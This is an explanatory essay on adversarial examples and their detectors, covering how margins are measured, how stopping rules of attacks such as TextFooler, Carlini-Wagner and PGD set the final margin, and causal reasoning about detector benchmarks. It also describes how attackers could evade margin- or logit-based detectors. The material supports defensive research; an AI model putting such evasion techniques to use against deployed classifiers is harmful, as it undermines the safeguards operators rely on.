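# Whether detectors of adversarial examples respond to small decision margins, and how to test it

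## Adversarial examples, detectors and three measures of margin

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning classifier labels it differently, although a person would not. The practice is older than deep learning. Yuan, He and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples*, mention spammers who added characters to their emails to get past filters. A detector is a second procedure that runs beside the classifier and flags inputs that look adversarial, so that the operator can reject them or check them by hand.

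A flag alone doesn't show what a detector is responding to. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) describes an attack on a classifier of film reviews, using the sentence "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." The attack replaced "contrived situations" with "engineered circumstances" and "totally" with "fully", which flipped the predicted label, though any reader would still see a bad review. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the classifier now gives "positive" a probability of 0.52 and "negative" 0.48, and that a detector flags the review. The detector may be responding to some trace of the attack, such as the stilted wording. Or it may flag everything on which the two classes nearly tie, in which case it would flag an unaltered, lukewarm review just as readily, and would miss the same attack if the attacker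 had continued until "positive" reached 0.95.

### Classifiers and attacked inputs

Li, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *A Review of Adversarial Attack and Defense for Classification Methods*, describe a classifier as a function that returns one score per class and predicts the class with the highest score. In a neural network the raw scores are the logits z₁, z₂ and so on, and the softmax function turns them into positive numbers that sum to one:

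pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

These are the "probabilities" in the film-review case. Li and colleagues warn that such scores are very often not probabilities, so an output of 0.52 does not mean that 52% of similar reviews are positive. Adding the same constant to every logit does not change the softmax output, so only differences between logits affect it.

The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which two classes tie for the highest score. *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2023) defines it for each class as the inputs where that class's logit equals the largest logit among the other classes. An attack moves an input across this boundary.

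The perturbation budget, usually written ε, is how far an attack may move the input. If x is the original and x* the attacked version, the attacker needs the model to give x* a different label while the size of the change, ‖x* − x‖, stays within ε. For images, this size is often the largest change to any single pixel value (the ℓ∞ norm). *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues, 2024) mostly uses a budget of 8/255, or eight steps on the usual 0–255 scale. Text has no equivalent measure of distance. Jin and colleagues require the new sentence to score above a threshold on an automatic measure of similarity in meaning. *ADDMU* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2022), a paper on detectors for text, defines the requirement as a list of yes-or-no constraints on grammar and meaning.

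All of these stand in for the condition that a person would not change the label, and they can fail. Yin and colleagues show an attack that turned a film's "bright sheen" into a "bad sheen". The classifier was right to change its label, so the result isn't an adversarial example, even if the attack software recorded a success, and a detector that lets it pass has made no mistake. Failed attacks also fall outside the definition, since the label never changed. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2021), a review of image detectors, therefore computes detection rates over successful attacks only.

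### Detectors and how to score them

A detector computes a number for each input and flags the input if the number exceeds a threshold. It need not recover the right label, and Aldahdooh and colleagues use this to separate detection from defence, which aims to classify attacked inputs correctly. Surveys sort detectors in different ways (*Feature Squeezing* (2017) has three groups, *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) has four). For the question of margins it helps to sort them by what they measure:

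- Output-score detectors use the classifier's own logits or probabilities. The simplest is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) introduced for a different job, spotting errors and unfamiliar inputs: the lower the top probability, the more suspect the input.
- Feature detectors take the network's internal representation of the input and measure how densely the training data lie around it, or how far away the nearest ones are.
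- Stability detectors alter the input or the network a little and measure how much the output moves. *Feature Squeezing*, for instance, compares the prediction on an image with the prediction on a coarser or smoothed copy.
- Artefact detectors look for traces in the input itself, such as pixel statistics unlike those of natural photographs, or a sentence to which a language model assigns a very low probability.

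Only the first kind uses the near-tie directly as input. Experiments are needed to determine whether the others depend on it indirectly.

A small example shows how the usual metrics work. A detector scores four attacked and five clean inputs as one minus the MSP. The attacked inputs score 0.48 (the film review), 0.45, 0.31 and 0.12, and the clean ones score 0.40, 0.15, 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01. The true positive rate is the share of attacked inputs the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean inputs it flags.

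| Threshold | Attacked inputs above it | True positive rate | Clean inputs above it | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 2 of 4 | 0.50 | 0 of 5 | 0.00 |
| 0.30 | 3 of 4 | 0.75 | 1 of 5 | 0.20 |
| 0.10 | 4 of 4 | 1.00 | 2 of 5 | 0.40 |

Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also raises more false alarms. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises performance across all thresholds. It equals the chance that a random attacked input scores higher than a random clean one, with ties counted as half. In this example, the four attacked inputs score higher than 5, 5, 4 and 3 of the five clean inputs. That is 17 of the 20 pairs, so the AUROC is 17/20 = 0.85. Guessing gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means that clean inputs tend to score higher.

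The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so transformations that preserve the order do not change it. It averages over thresholds that nobody would use, so papers also report results at a fixed operating point. Yin and colleagues report the true positive rate at a threshold where the false positive rate is at most 0.1, and Ngnawé and colleagues report the false positive rate at a true positive rate of 95%.

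*ADDMU* defines the true positive rate as the share of flagged inputs that are attacks, which is the definition of precision, but its reported numbers fit the ordinary definition, the share of attacks that are flagged. For example, one row reports a true positive rate of 67.1% at a false positive rate of 10%, on equal numbers of attacked and clean inputs. Under the ordinary definition, these rates give an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and true positive rate) of 75.8%, which matches the F1 score in that row.

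Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, but generally not an F1 of 0.5. For example, a detector that flags 10% of all inputs at random has true and false positive rates of 0.1, and its F1 on a balanced test set is about 0.17.

### Probability gap, logit margin and input distance

"Close to the boundary" can mean three different things. Number the classes of a given input from most to least probable, so that p₁ and z₁ belong to the predicted class and p₂ and z₂ to the runner-up. Then

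probability gap: g = p₁ − p₂

logit margin: m = z₁ − z₂

input distance: d(x) = the smallest ‖δ‖ for which x + δ gets a different label from x

Papers differ on which of these they call "the margin". Yin and colleagues describe an example as near the boundary when its top two probabilities are close. *MMA Training* (2018), a paper on training robust classifiers, uses "margin" only for the input distance and measures it from the true label, so an input that the classifier already gets wrong has a margin of zero. This convention is useless for studying detectors, because every successful attack produces a wrong label and would therefore have a margin of zero. The definition above follows Ngnawé and colleagues and measures from the predicted label, right or wrong.

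With two classes, the gap and the logit margin carry the same information. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by exp(z₁) gives

p₁ = 1 / (1 + e^(−m)) and p₂ = e^(−m) / (1 + e^(−m))

Subtract, then multiply top and bottom by e^(m/2):

g = (1 − e^(−m)) / (1 + e^(−m)) = (e^(m/2) − e^(−m/2)) / (e^(m/2) + e^(−m/2)) = tanh(m/2)

| Logit margin m | Top probability p₁ | Probability gap g |
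|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0.52 | 0.04 |
| 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| 8 | 0.9997 | 0.9993 |

The first row is the film review. Since tanh is an increasing function, the two measures rank inputs identically and so have the same AUROC as detectors. The MSP also gives the same ranking and AUROC, because p₁ = (1 + g)/2.

With more than two classes, the ratio p₁/p₂ is still e^m, but the other classes take some of the probability, so the formula becomes g = (p₁ + p₂) · tanh(m/2). The top probability (the MSP) no longer determines the gap by itself. For example, Yin and colleagues print an attacked news item whose predicted class has a probability of 57%. If the classifier chooses among four topics, as in the news dataset they use, the runner-up could hold all of the other 43%, which would be close to a tie with a gap of 0.14, or the three other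 topics could share it equally, for a gap of 0.43.

Ngnawé and colleagues note that computing the input distance exactly is intractable for deep networks, so in practice researchers search for a nearby point with another label. The distance to the closest such point they find is an upper bound on the true value. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) runs the search separately against every other class, keeps the shortest result, and treats a point as lying on the boundary once the two classes' logits differ by less than a small tolerance. For text, researchers can count changed words instead, but then there may be no sentence on which the classes tie exactly.

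### How the measures come apart

Probabilities saturate as the logit margin grows. A gap of 0.99 between the probabilities of two classes corresponds to a logit margin of about 5.3, so all larger margins give gaps between 0.99 and 1. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, margins of 20 and 40 both give a top probability of exactly 1, so a detector needs the logits, not just the stored probabilities, to tell which input has the larger margin. The same rounding also hinders attacks. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) describes how the gradient of the usual training loss, which many attacks follow, becomes exactly zero once the correct class has a probability near 1.

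Rescaling the logits changes both output measures but not the input distance. Multiplying every logit by 20, for example, leaves the predicted label of every input the same, so the boundary doesn't move and, as *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) points out, neither do the adversarial examples. But a logit margin of 0.2 becomes 4, and with two classes the probability gap rises from 0.10 to 0.96. A factor below one shrinks both measures, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021) describes the softmax output flattening towards equal probabilities. Within one two-class model, rescaling doesn't affect the AUROC, because the order of the inputs stays the same. However, a threshold on the gap, or a statement that an attack reached "high confidence", has no fixed meaning from one model to another.

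Steepness also matters, because close to the boundary the input distance is roughly the logit margin divided by the rate at which that margin changes as the input moves (the norm of its gradient). *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions* (2018) uses a first-order estimate of this kind. Suppose one input has a logit margin of 0.2 in a flat region, where the margin changes by 0.1 per unit of distance, and another input to the same network has a margin of 4 in a steep region, where it changes by 40 per unit. The estimated distances are 2 and 0.1, so the input with the smaller logit margin is estimated to be twenty times farther from the boundary.

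If the logit margin m can never change by more than L per unit of distance, then m ≤ L·d, where d is the input's distance from the decision boundary. A large logit margin therefore guarantees some distance from the boundary, but a small one doesn't guarantee that the boundary is close, because the logit margin may change slowly around that input. Ngnawé and colleagues point out that, even under such a limit, the input farther from the boundary can have the smaller logit margin. How closely the ranking of inputs by logit margin matches their ranking by distance has to be measured for each model.

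Undoing an attack restores the original label, so the input distance of an adversarial example cannot exceed the size of the change that produced it: d(x*) ≤ ‖x* − x‖ ≤ ε. This holds however confident the classifier is in the wrong class. Yin and colleagues use the term "far-boundary" for examples made by continuing the attack until the wrong class reaches a set probability. These examples are therefore far from the boundary only in probability. Their input distance is still within the attacker's budget, as is that of most clean inputs in a network without special training for robustness.

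## How an attack's stopping rule sets the margin

An attack's stopping rule largely determines how close to a tie the classifier ends up. *An Efficient and Margin-Approaching Zero-Confidence Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, Chang and colleagues, 2019) divides attacks on image classifiers into two families. A zero-confidence attack searches for the smallest change that alters the label, so it finishes almost exactly on the decision boundary. A fixed-perturbation attack sets a limit ε on the size of the change and searches within it for the change most likely to cause an error, which can carry the input well past the boundary. Attacks on text fit neither description neatly, but the one that altered the film review above stops as soon as the classifier gives a wrong label.

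### Word substitution until the label flips

Jin and colleagues call that attack TextFooler. It needs only the classifier's predictions and scores, and it works as follows:

1. It deletes each word in turn and records how far the score of the original label falls. It ranks the words by this fall and skips function words such as "the" and "when".
2. For the highest-ranked word it collects up to 50 near-synonyms, drops those with a different part of speech, and tries the rest in the sentence. It discards any candidate that changes the sentence's meaning too much.
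3. If some candidates flip the label, it takes the one whose sentence is closest in meaning to the original, and stops.
4. If none does, it inserts the candidate that lowers the original label's probability most, and returns to step 2 with the next word.

The margin depends on step 3, where the attack stops at the first flip and chooses among flipping candidates without considering how confident the classifier is in the new label. Stopping at the first flip tends to leave a small gap but doesn't guarantee one, because the attack has to swap whole words. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that after three substitutions the true class still leads by 0.2 logits. One candidate for the fourth word would reduce that lead by 0.4 logits, flipping the label with a probability gap of 0.10. Another would reduce it by 2.2 logits and leave a gap of 0.76. TextFooler chooses the second if it is the better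 synonym.

The usual metrics for text attacks also favour stopping early. Jin and colleagues report the classifier's accuracy after the attack, the share of words changed, the similarity in meaning and the number of queries. Continuing after the flip would not change the accuracy and would generally worsen the other three. Against the language model BERT, TextFooler changed 16.7% of the words in film reviews that averaged 20 words, or about three words per review, and 6.1% in reviews that averaged 215 words, or about thirteen. With only about three substitutions, each one has to shift the score a long way, so overshoots are probably larger on short texts, though this is inferred from the word counts rather than measured.

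### Attacks that seek the nearest boundary point

At the nearest input with a different label, the original class and the wrong class always have equal scores. If the wrong class scored clearly higher there, the attacker could move slightly back towards the original and keep the wrong label, so that input would not be the nearest. A perfect minimum-distance attack therefore produces a margin of zero.

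Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, proposed a fast approximation. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes the simplest case: for a linear classifier with two classes, the nearest boundary point is the perpendicular projection of the input onto the boundary, and a single step reaches it. A deep network isn't linear, so DeepFool repeats the step. *Detecting Adversarial Examples in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) gives the formulas. At the current image xₖ, the attack computes for every class ℓ other than the original class ℓ₀

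|f_ℓ(xₖ) − f_ℓ₀(xₖ)| / ‖∇f_ℓ(xₖ) − ∇f_ℓ₀(xₖ)‖₂

where f_ℓ is the network's output for class ℓ. This is the first-order distance estimate from the previous section. DeepFool moves the image by the smallest of these distances, towards the corresponding boundary, and stops once the label differs.

On an exactly linear classifier, the step would end in a tie, so an attack of this kind needs a small overshoot. Zhang and colleagues say it is common to require the wrong class to lead by a small fixed amount.

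An attack that stops at the first label change, as DeepFool does, ends near a boundary, but not necessarily the nearest one. Zhang and colleagues compared DeepFool with their own attack on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. Within an ℓ₂ change of 25 (the square root of the summed squared pixel changes, on the 0–255 scale), DeepFool succeeded on 52.6% of images and their attack on 73.9%, so many of DeepFool's examples were farther from their originals than necessary.

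A later attack, DDN (decoupled direction and norm), keeps running after the label flips, but it uses the remaining iterations to look for a shorter change rather than to raise the classifier's confidence in the wrong class. According to the listing in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), each iteration takes a gradient step and then rescales the total change to a chosen length. If the result fools the classifier, the attack reduces that length for the next iteration; otherwise it increases the length. The image therefore moves back and forth across the boundary, and the attack keeps the shortest change that worked. In one set of targeted attacks, where the attacker picks the wrong class in advance, *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2018) reports a mean ℓ₂ change of 1.026 after 100 iterations, 0.902 after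 300 and 0.844 after 1,000.

### The Carlini-Wagner objective and kappa

Carlini and Wagner, in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), made the final margin a setting. For a target class t, their attack searches for the altered image x′ that minimises

‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · f(x′), with f(x′) = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ Zᵢ(x′) − Zₜ(x′), −κ )

Here Zᵢ is the logit of class i, and the constant c sets the balance between keeping the change small and making the attack succeed. As long as another class leads, f is positive, and the attack lowers it by raising the target's logit relative to the highest other logit. Once the target leads by κ (kappa), f stays at −κ, and a larger lead doesn't lower it further. Only the distance term still varies, and reducing it moves the image back towards the original. A search that converges therefore ends with a logit margin of about κ.

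κ = 5 leaves a probability gap of 0.99 by the two-class conversion given earlier. Carlini and Wagner used κ = 0, and *Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last Hidden Layer Activations for Adversarial Robustness* (2022) notes that this default generally leaves examples close to the boundary. A statement that a detector withstood "the Carlini-Wagner attack" is therefore incomplete without the value of κ. For example, *Towards Robust Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2017) found that an adapted version of the attack with κ = 0 got past a density-based detector but not a check on confidence.

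Attackers can have practical reasons to avoid a tie. *Explainability and Adversarial Robustness for RNNs* (2019) applied the attack to a classifier that separates malicious network traffic from benign. Delays between attacker and victim would change the timing of the packets, which might push an example exactly on the boundary back to the malicious side. The paper therefore set the attack's target at a 0.2-logit lead for "benign", which corresponds to a probability of 55%.

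Large values of κ have less predictable effects. *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) reports that raising κ generally, but not consistently, raised the probability of the wrong class and shrank the gradient at the adversarial example. The average probability was highest at a κ of about 1,000, but at high attack strength a κ of about 10 could already bring it to almost 100%. If κ is set to a lead that the network's logits never reach, f never levels off, and κ no longer indicates the margin that the attack leaves.

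### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Madry and colleagues proposed in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), belongs to the fixed-perturbation family. *Finite Gaussian Neurons* (2023) writes step s as

xₛ = P(xₛ₋₁ + α · sign(∇ₓL))

where L is the classifier's training loss for the true label, α is the step size, and P moves any pixel that has left the budget back to its limit. The loss keeps rising as the true class loses probability, before the flip and after it, and the formula contains no reward for a small change. Madry and colleagues used between 7 and 100 steps. An implementation can add a check that stops at the first wrong label, but the plain algorithm runs through its whole step count.

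For example, suppose a two-class classifier's logit difference is a linear function of the pixels, which range from 0 to 1, and the absolute values of its weights add up to 100. The true class starts with a lead of 3 logits. Each attack step shifts every pixel by 1/255 in the direction that favours the wrong class, which reduces the lead by 100/255, or about 0.39.

| Step | Lead of the true class (logits) | Predicted class | Probability gap |
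|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 3.00 | true | 0.905 |
| 4 | 1.43 | true | 0.614 |
| 7 | 0.25 | true | 0.127 |
| 8 | −0.14 | wrong | 0.069 |
| 10 | −0.92 | wrong | 0.431 |
| 15 | −2.88 | wrong | 0.894 |
| 16 | −3.27 | wrong | 0.927 |
| 20 | −4.84 | wrong | 0.984 |

An attack that stops as soon as the predicted class changes ends at step 8 with a gap of about 0.07. DeepFool would cover the 3 logits in one step and, with a 2% overshoot, leave a gap of 0.03. Twenty steps of PGD leave a gap of 0.98, larger than the clean image's. From step 16 onwards, a detector that flags small gaps gives the attacked image a lower score than the clean image.

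Papers often describe attacks as "iterative", but that label doesn't indicate whether an attack stops near the decision boundary. DDN can run for 1,000 iterations and end at a tie between classes, while PGD can run for 20 and end with the model nearly certain of the wrong class. The name "PGD" doesn't indicate where the attack stops either, since Zhang and colleagues mention a variant that searches for the smallest budget that works, which turns PGD into a zero-confidence attack.

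The margin depends on the budget ε as well as the step count. Twenty steps of 1/255 in a constant direction need a budget of at least 20/255. With ε = 8/255, the projection would keep the linear example at its step-8 position however long the attack ran. The wrong class can lead by at most 100ε − 3 logits in that example, which is 0.14 for ε = 8/255.

An attack on an ordinary deep network usually has more budget than it needs to cross the decision boundary. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on a normally trained CIFAR-10 network, their attack succeeded 87.3% of the time when it could change each pixel by no more than one level out of 255. A budget of 8/255 is therefore at least eight times what most of those images need, and PGD can use the rest to raise the network's confidence in the wrong class. Networks trained to resist attacks are harder to fool. On a classifier of handwritten digits trained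 against PGD, with a budget of 0.3 on the 0–1 scale, the same attack succeeded only 11.16% of the time. The few examples that cross such a network's decision boundary may well end close to it, even when the attack uses its full budget.

### Margins after different attacks

*Adversarial Examples Detection Beyond Image Space* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2021) compared the logit margins of 500 clean images with those of images from several attacks. DDN and EAD, which both make very slight changes, left low margins. PGD, run for ten steps with a budget of 0.03 (about 8/255) and a step size of 0.005, left high ones. Chen and colleagues concluded that stronger perturbations go with higher confidence. That agrees with the linear example, where every step past the boundary increases both the size of the change and the confidence. But the attacks also differ in their stopping rules and in how they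 measure the size of a change, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of size. DDN's small changes and low margins both result from its return to the boundary.

Their detector combines two networks. One detects pixel traces in the image, and the other takes as input the gradient of −log p₁ with respect to the image, where p₁ is the probability of the predicted class. Since −log p₁ is large when the classifier is unsure, this gradient reflects the classifier's confidence as well as its steepness around the image. Chen and colleagues then removed parts of the detector and measured its accuracy against DDN and Carlini-Wagner with κ = 1 on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

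| What the detector receives | DDN: accuracy (%) | Carlini-Wagner, κ = 1: accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Image and gradient | 91.47 | 96.05 |
| Gradient only | 91.07 | 68.47 |
| Image only | 76.19 | 92.16 |
| Logits only | 75.75 | 60.61 |

For DDN, adding the image to the gradient barely improves accuracy, whereas for Carlini-Wagner most of the accuracy comes from the pixels. One would expect this if the gradient network relies partly on low confidence, which is more pronounced after DDN. In the last row, a small network received the raw logits and had to learn to find the two largest and subtract them, so that row is not a clean measure of what the margin alone can do.

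PGD was the easiest attack to detect in this comparison, despite its high margins. On ImageNet, the four older detectors that Chen and colleagues tested scored between 95.55% and 99.68% on PGD, compared with 61.41% to 69.63% on DDN. Small margins can't explain the PGD results. Chen and colleagues point to pixel traces, since larger changes leave more of them.

Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2024) observed both directions in *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty*. They worked mainly with ResNet-18 networks, a standard design for image classification, and attacked only test images that the network had classified correctly. They kept the successful attacks and computed how well various uncertainty measures separated them from the original images. One measure was the entropy of the attacked network's output, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, which is near zero when one class has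 almost all the probability. With two classes, entropy falls as the probability gap grows.

Schweighofer and colleagues used PGD and the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which is a single PGD step of the full size. On a linear classifier the two would end at the same point, but a deep network's gradient changes along the way, and only PGD can adjust to it. With a budget of 8/255, FGSM raised the network's entropy and PGD lowered it. A detector that treats high entropy as suspicious therefore ranks the PGD examples as less suspicious than clean inputs. When they also scored PGD by treating low entropy as suspicious, the attacked network's own entropy separated PGD examples from clean inputs better than any other measure they tried. They do not offer this as a defence, because it relies on knowing beforehand that the attack made the network very confident.

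### Flagging unusually large logits

A detector can also be designed to look for excess confidence. In *Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense*, Ozbulak, Van Messem and De Neve (2019) studied what they call over-optimised examples, produced by continuing an attack after the wrong class has reached a probability of 1. They generated 1,000 adversarial examples against ResNet-50, a larger network of the same family, using 100 optimisation steps. Some came from Carlini-Wagner with κ = 40, others from an iterated form of FGSM that closely resembles PGD. In both cases the top probability rose to 1 within a few iterations and stayed there, while the largest logit kept growing. In one illustration, three altered versions of an arctic fox photograph all received the label "radio" with a probability of 1, although their logits were very different.

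Their detector flags an image if its largest logit exceeds a threshold for the predicted class:

T = Q₃ + k · (Q₃ − Q₁)

Q₁ and Q₃ are the lower and upper quartiles of that logit among training images that the network classifies correctly. If the quartiles were 10 and 14, k = 3 would put the threshold at 26. With k = 3, the detector wrongly flagged at most 0.07% of genuine images across five combinations of dataset and network. Ozbulak and colleagues also looked for the smallest k that flagged no genuine image, and found values between 2.2 and 4.9. They chose these values to avoid false alarms on the test images as well as the training images, so the absence of false alarms on those images doesn't predict the rate on new data.

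They then searched for the adversarial example with the highest logit in each class and computed how much of the range up to that logit lay above the threshold. The share was 26% for handwritten digits, 68% for CIFAR-10 and between 75% and 89% for three ImageNet networks. The 89% means that the threshold was, on average, about 11% of the highest logit the attacks could produce. Ozbulak and colleagues present these shares as the approximate proportion of adversarial examples detected, but that would be correct only if the examples' logits were spread evenly over the range. An attack that stops as soon as the predicted class changes does not spread them evenly.

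The largest logit also differs from the logit margin, which is the gap between the two largest logits. Adding 10 to every logit would raise the largest logit but leave the margin unchanged. The two tend to rise together under attacks that push one class far above the rest, but a test for excess margin would have to use the gap.

Ozbulak and colleagues concede that an attacker who knows the threshold can cap the logits during the attack, and they propose the method only as a first filter that takes little computation. Schweighofer and colleagues likewise concede that an attack could limit how far the entropy departs from its original value. In the linear example, the attacker would only have to stop at step 15, where the gap is 0.894, close to the clean image's 0.905.

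## What it means to detect a small margin instead of an attack

A detector that flags small margins can score as well as one that flags traces of tampering if all the attacks in the benchmark stop at the first wrong label. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that performs well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions. In the paper's toy example, a small network learned to tell stars from moons using images that always had stars at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. The network did well on new images with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the layout changed, because it had learned location instead of shape. Tests with the original layout couldn't have revealed this, because classifying by shape, location or the number of white pixels (the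 moons were smaller) would have given the right answer every time.

The near-tie is a shortcut in a detector's benchmark, as location is in the stars and moons example. One difference is that many detectors never train on attacked inputs. The MSP, for example, is a fixed formula, so it cannot have learned the shortcut from examples. It happens to suit attacks that stop early. Tuning can also introduce the shortcut. Yin and colleagues trained none of their detectors on attacked inputs, but they used attacked validation examples to choose the settings of two.

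### The argument, premise by premise

Yin and colleagues conclude that existing text detectors "identify examples near the decision boundaries, instead of adversarial examples". Spelled out for a given detector and test, the argument is:

1. The attacks in the test leave small margins.
2. Most clean inputs in the test have large margins.
3. The detector's score rises as the margin shrinks.
4. At equal margin, the score does not separate attacked from clean inputs.
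5. So the detector succeeds on this test because of the margin.

The equal-margin premise does most of the work. Let S be the score, M the margin and A the group (attacked or clean). The premise says that P(S | M, A) = P(S | M), so the distribution of scores within each group is

P(S = s | A) = Σₘ P(S = s | M = m) · P(M = m | A)

The first factor is the same for both groups, so their scores can differ only because their margins do. At any given false positive rate, therefore, no threshold on the score catches more attacks than the best rule based on the margin alone. If such a detector succeeds at all, the two groups must have different margins and the score must vary with the margin. The other premises add that *small* margins raise the score. A detector that flags unusually confident predictions could also satisfy the equal-margin premise, but it would be responding to large margins.

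The argument fails without the equal-margin premise. Suppose a test has 100 attacked inputs, all with a probability gap of 0.05, and 100 clean inputs, of which 90 have a gap of 0.95 and ten have a gap of 0.05. A detector that responds only to pixel traces scores every attacked input 1 and every clean input 0. Its score correlates with the gap at −0.90, although it never measures the gap. The attacks leave small margins, most clean inputs have large ones, and the score rises as the margin shrinks, yet the conclusion is false. A detector that flags small gaps would have an AUROC of 0.95 on the same test, close to the trace detector's 1.0. The two detectors differ only on the ten clean inputs with a gap of 0.05. Among all inputs with that gap, the trace detector still has an AUROC of 1.0, while the gap detector has 0.5.

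Spisak (2021), in *Statistical quantification of confounding bias in predictive modelling*, makes the same point about medical prediction. A model that makes no use of a variable can still produce outputs that correlate with it, because the variable correlates with what the model predicts. He therefore separates two hypotheses. Under the "full confounder" hypothesis, the prediction is independent of the target once the confounder is known. For a detector, the prediction is the score, the target is whether the input was attacked, and the confounder is the margin, so this is the equal-margin premise. Under the "partial confounder" hypothesis, the prediction is independent of the confounder once the target is known, so a detector's score would not vary with the margin among attacked inputs, or among clean ones. The trace detector in the example fits this second hypothesis. Evidence against the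 partial confounder hypothesis shows that the score varies with the margin within a group, but does not show whether the score also carries other information.

Whether an attack leaves a small margin depends on the attack and on how the margin is measured. Ngnawé and colleagues found very small logit margins on the adversarial examples they had used to estimate input distance. Even the 99th percentile was well below the threshold below which their method flags an input as fragile. But PGD can leave large logit margins. On input distance, *The Odds are Odd* (2019) reports that natural images were slightly closer to the boundary than adversarial ones, measured along the line between the two. This doesn't show that either distance was large, but it weakens the idea that attacked inputs are the ones near the boundary.

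A dataset with many ambiguous clean inputs would refute the premise about clean margins. Yin and colleagues chose the target probability for their far-boundary attacks so that the classifier would be about as confident, on average, on attacked inputs as on clean ones. They used 0.9 for three datasets but only 0.7 for SNLI, in which the classifier judges how two sentences relate, so SNLI's clean inputs are presumably more ambiguous.

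Showing that the score stays flat or falls as the margin shrinks would refute the premise about the score. Yin and colleagues found the opposite for a density-based detector, which caught attacks with smaller margins on average than those it missed. They compared only attacked inputs, so the result doesn't establish the equal-margin premise, which must also be tested on clean inputs with the same margins. A detector that separates attacked from clean inputs at equal margins refutes that premise, although its score may still depend partly on the margin.

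### The margin as a consequence of the attack

An attack changes the input, which changes the classifier's margin. How far the margin moves depends largely on the attack's stopping rule and budget. The attack also changes other features, such as pixel noise, word choice or the network's internal representation. The detector's score may respond to the margin, to these other features, or to both.

In this picture the margin is a mediator, which *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* defines as a variable that the exposure (here, the attack) causes and that in turn causes the outcome (the detector's score). A confounder in the causal sense would be an outside cause of both exposure and outcome. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) gives the example of a classifier of landbirds and waterbirds. A bird's characteristics determine both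 where it lives and which class it belongs to, so the background of a photograph correlates with the class without causing it. An adversarial example's margin isn't a confounder in this sense, because it doesn't cause anybody to attack.

People call the margin a confounder anyway. The same survey notes that many machine-learning papers use "confounder" for a shortcut feature, and recommends "shortcut" instead. Spisak applies the word to age, head movement in a scanner and differences between hospitals, without requiring that any of them cause the target. Each of these is a rival explanation for a good result, as the margin is for a detector's good result.

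A shortcut can arise without a common cause. In the survey's example, the chain A → B → C, a model can predict C from A until somebody intervenes on C. A margin-based detector works in the other direction. It infers an attack from its effect, a small margin, and fails when the attacker changes the margin by choosing a different stopping rule.

Whether the margin counts as a shortcut also depends on the task. The survey calls a correlation spurious when it links the target to a feature that is irrelevant to the intended solution. The margin is not what the operator wants to detect if the task is to find attacks, but it may be the right thing to measure if the task is to find predictions that a tiny change would overturn. The survey also describes correlations that come from how people collect the data, as when only the waterbird photographs have a photographer's signature. A benchmark in which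 every attack stops early has the same kind of flaw if some real attackers do not stop early.

### What holding the margin fixed estimates

Comparing attacked and clean inputs at equal margins removes any effect the attack has on the detector's score through the margin. In epidemiology, adjusting for a mediator in this way is usually a mistake when the aim is to estimate an exposure's total effect. Smit, Boroumand and colleagues (2026), in *Not always towards the null*, point out that if the whole effect runs through one mediator, adjusting for it gives an estimate of exactly zero. So an AUROC of 0.5 at equal margins doesn't mean that the detector misses attacks. It may still catch nearly all attacks that stop early, which is useful to an operator who faces only those.

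The equal-margin comparison tests whether an attack affects the score by any route other than the margin. *Implementation and reporting of causal mediation analysis in 2015* calls the corresponding quantity the controlled direct effect, which is the average change in the outcome when the exposure changes and the mediator stays at a fixed level.

Holding the margin fixed can also make a detector look better. In a simulation by Smit and colleagues, education lowered breast cancer risk by reducing smoking but raised it by other routes. The risk difference was 0.02 without adjustment for smoking and 0.13 with it. Something similar could happen to a detector that responds both to small margins and to pixel noise. After PGD, the noise raises the detector's score and the large margin lowers it. Matching the margins removes the second effect, so the detector may do better in the matched comparison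 than against unmatched attacks.

If the AUROC is 0.90 overall and 0.60 at equal margins, that does not necessarily mean the margin accounts for the difference of 0.30. According to *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data*, effects can be subtracted this way only if the exposure and mediator do not interact and nothing confounds the mediator and the outcome. When they do interact, the direct effect differs from one level of the mediator to another. For example, an attack that barely crosses the boundary may leave little noise, while one that goes far beyond it leaves a lot, so a detector could do poorly at a gap of 0.05 and well at 0.95, which a single average would hide.

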